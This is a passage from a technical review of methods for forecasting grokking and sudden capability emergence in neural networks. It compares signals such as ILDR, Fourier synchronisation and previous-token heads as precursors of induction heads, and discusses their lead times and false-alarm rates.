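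Computing ILDR requires the test answers, so anyone who can compute it can also compute test accuracy. Golwala compares ILDR with the weight norm and a gradient-based measure, but not with test accuracy. In five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the ILDR alarm was 7% in one, 32–37% in three and 99% in the last (chance was about 1%). The transition was well under way by then in most of these runs, so an alarm set at 2% test accuracy might have gone off just as early.

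Golwala's tests had no separate group of runs that fail to generalise. But in one experiment, Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth as soon as the alarm went off, and two of three networks had not grokked by step 20,000. So even a correct alarm doesn't guarantee generalisation if the training settings change afterwards.

Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, switch off a random 30% of a network's neurons, measure test accuracy, and repeat this 100 times with different neurons. In their modulo 53 network, the variance of the 100 results was negligible during the plateau, rose quickly as generalisation began, and fell again once test accuracy was high. If the average result is m, the variance can't exceed m(1 − m), so it has to stay close to zero until the network gets some test pairs right with neurons switched off. The variance is unlikely to give much more warning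 than accuracy does, and Salah and Yevick report neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate.

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, which requires knowing the order of the numbers but no test data. They find that this distance moves almost identically with test loss, so it is a good substitute for test loss but does not warn that test loss is about to fall.

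Sivasankar's signal, Fourier synchronisation, measures whether neurons share a frequency. For each neuron, Sivasankar averages the activation over all inputs with the same answer and finds the frequency of the strongest wave in these averages. The score depends on how many neurons share the most common frequency, and is about 0 at chance level and 1 when all neurons share it. The alarm goes off when the score stays at 0.5 or above for 500 steps.

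An earlier version of the paper, which Khanh cites, reported that synchronisation preceded grokking by a mean of about 1,700 steps on modular addition, and described it as a causal precursor. Sivasankar has since withdrawn the causal and predictive claims. The significance test did not work, and the experiment behind the causal claim had changed weight decay rather than synchronisation.

In the new experiments on multiplication, synchronisation came before grokking by an average of 1,960 steps modulo 59, 1,237 modulo 97 and 405 modulo 113. Across all nine tasks, the correlation between a run's synchronisation time and its grokking time was only 0.18. Modulo 113, the standard deviation was 289 steps for the grokking step and 1,124 for the gap between synchronisation and grokking. Predicting the average grokking step for every run would therefore have been about four times as accurate as waiting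 for synchronisation and adding the average gap.

The result also depends on knowing the structure of multiplication. When Sivasankar listed the answers modulo 97 in order of powers, which makes the waves regular, 17 of 20 networks reached the threshold before grokking. Only one did when the same answers were in their usual order.

Unlike restricted and excluded loss, these signals can all be computed without the finished network. They differ in what else they require and in how well researchers have tested them on networks that failed to generalise.

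| Signal | Test data needed | Task structure needed | Runs that did not generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss oscillations | No | No | Included, but no alarm rule |
| Commutator defect | No | No | Included, but alarms not counted |
| Wang and colleagues' fitting error | No | No | 12, half of which set off the main alarm |
| ILDR | Inputs and answers | No | No separate group |
| Variance under dropout | Inputs and answers | No | No false-alarm test |
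| Fourier synchronisation | Inputs and answers | Yes | One of 180 |

### Forecasts of grokking that count failures

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested forecasters under much stricter rules, on 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Each forecaster used only the record of a run so far and could raise one alarm. Howe set each forecaster's alarm threshold on a separate set of runs, allowing false alarms on at most 5% of those that never generalised. Some runs included interventions, such as holding the weight norm fixed, which shifted the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

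On handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several measures predicted grokking a median of 10,400 steps ahead, or 60% of the delay. It gave no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. Howe then wrote down predictions for new runs before training them, and on those runs the forecaster predicted grokking 18,000 steps ahead. This is the best evidence so far that someone can forecast grokking during a run.

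The success did not carry over to different training conditions. When Howe set the thresholds on ordinary runs and tested the forecasters on runs with interventions, the lead from the weight norm fell to zero. The combined forecaster also failed, because the interventions disturbed the measures that had prevented false alarms. A simpler measure of what the network's features contained still gave a lead of 4,400–16,400 steps, but it was more prone to false alarms. Combining it with a range of weight norms taken from earlier studies, rather than fitted to these runs, gave a lead of 12,400 steps.

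In the strictest test so far, no forecaster could keep false alarms below 5% on modular arithmetic, the central task in most grokking research. Some networks that never generalised had apparently complete internal structure and showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before grokking. This is a more serious problem than the slight Fourier structure in the mirror-preserving split.

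Howe also describes a spectral indicator that needed no labels and looked excellent in validation, where it had a lead of 34,200 steps. In a confirmation test with criteria fixed beforehand, it gave false alarms on new runs that did not generalise. Howe then looked at individual runs and found that the indicator was mostly detecting the interventions. If an intervention changes a network's spectrum and also brings grokking forward, the spectrum will seem to predict grokking even if it contains no information about how close a particular network is to grokking.

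### Forecasts of induction heads

Howe had more success with a different sudden change, the formation of induction heads in language models. These attention heads continue repeated patterns. In the sequence A B C A B, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first B and predicts C. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which gives each position information about the token before it. This isn't grokking, because the network hasn't fitted its training data long before the improvement. But the forecasting problem is similar, and researchers know that the mechanism's first step is the previous-token head.

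Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random seeds. A run counted as having acquired the ability when its advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats, which means giving the right token about seven times the probability. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The early signal was a first-layer head's previous-token score reaching 0.10, which typically happened 975 steps earlier. Runs reached the two thresholds in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

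A threshold on the training loss had an equally high correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened. Howe therefore recommends reporting correlation and lead together. The networks' ability to copy repeated text also improved gradually before the sudden change. Of all the signals here, this early improvement is the closest to a slow early rise in test accuracy, but it did not help predict when the change would come (a correlation of −0.03).

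To forecast the event from the alarm, Howe measured the gap between them in 15 runs and calculated that about 90% of such gaps should be between 825 and 1,125 steps. For an alarm at step 5,400, the forecast would be steps 6,225 to 6,525. That range is 300 steps wide, while the events themselves were spread over 1,750 steps.

To test for false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not develop the ability, either because their language contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. After finalising the rule, Howe tested it on new networks under changed conditions.

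| Test | Events within the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings, held-out seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

Howe then looked for a case where the rule would fail. In a language where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, previous-token heads formed even in networks that could not develop induction heads, and all ten of these networks set off the alarm. The alarm had detected a part of the mechanism that also had another use. Requiring some improvement on repeated text at the same evaluation removed all ten false alarms, and this combined alarm had a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early improvement in behaviour therefore helped rule out false alarms, although it had been useless for timing.

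The fixed interval also failed when training ran at a different speed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the event 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, though, the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the event. Howe replaced the fixed interval with a proportional one, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and all five events at a new learning rate fell within it. The proportional interval is less precise, spanning 1,250 steps instead of 300 after an alarm at step 5,000.

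The results are impressive for a single ability in small networks, but the samples are small. Across all the experiments, none of the 33 networks that could not develop the ability set off a false alarm, counting the combined alarm where the simple one failed. That record is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. A rule that covered only 60% of events would also score five out of five about 8% of the time. Howe kept the advance predictions in a public repository with time stamps, but not in an outside registry.

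### Evidence from larger language models

Large language models show sudden changes with earlier signs inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one set of models in which induction heads formed during a narrow window of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of text. The models' ability to use earlier parts of a text improved sharply in the same window.

Howe looked for the earlier sign in public checkpoints from three model families. In five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, previous-token heads were already clear at about 1 billion tokens, when the models still had almost no advantage on repeated text. By the next checkpoint, at about 2 billion tokens, the advantage was large. In one OLMo-2 model, previous-token heads were present at 1 billion tokens, and the advantage had appeared by the 21-billion-token checkpoint. Previous-token heads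 came first in every family, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly how much earlier.

The five Pythia models also can't show whether an early signal can predict when an individual run will acquire the ability. They shared a batch size and context length, and all acquired the ability at the same checkpoint, so someone could have predicted every run correctly by always naming that checkpoint, without looking inside any of the models.

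*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines three models with about a billion parameters each. In all three, most of the attention heads in the final circuit were identifiable after 0.3–2% of training. The evidence comes from one training run per model, with ten checkpoints per run. In Pythia 1B, induction heads appeared at the same checkpoint as attention sinks, which are heads that direct much of their attention to the start of the text. More frequent checkpoints might show that these are two separate changes.

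Researchers have little to test in larger models or for other abilities. Nobody knows the internal precursor of most abilities that developers would want to forecast, and a company may train its largest model only once. Howe suggests that companies build a collection of smaller models that cannot acquire a given ability, so that they could at least measure how often false alarms occur.
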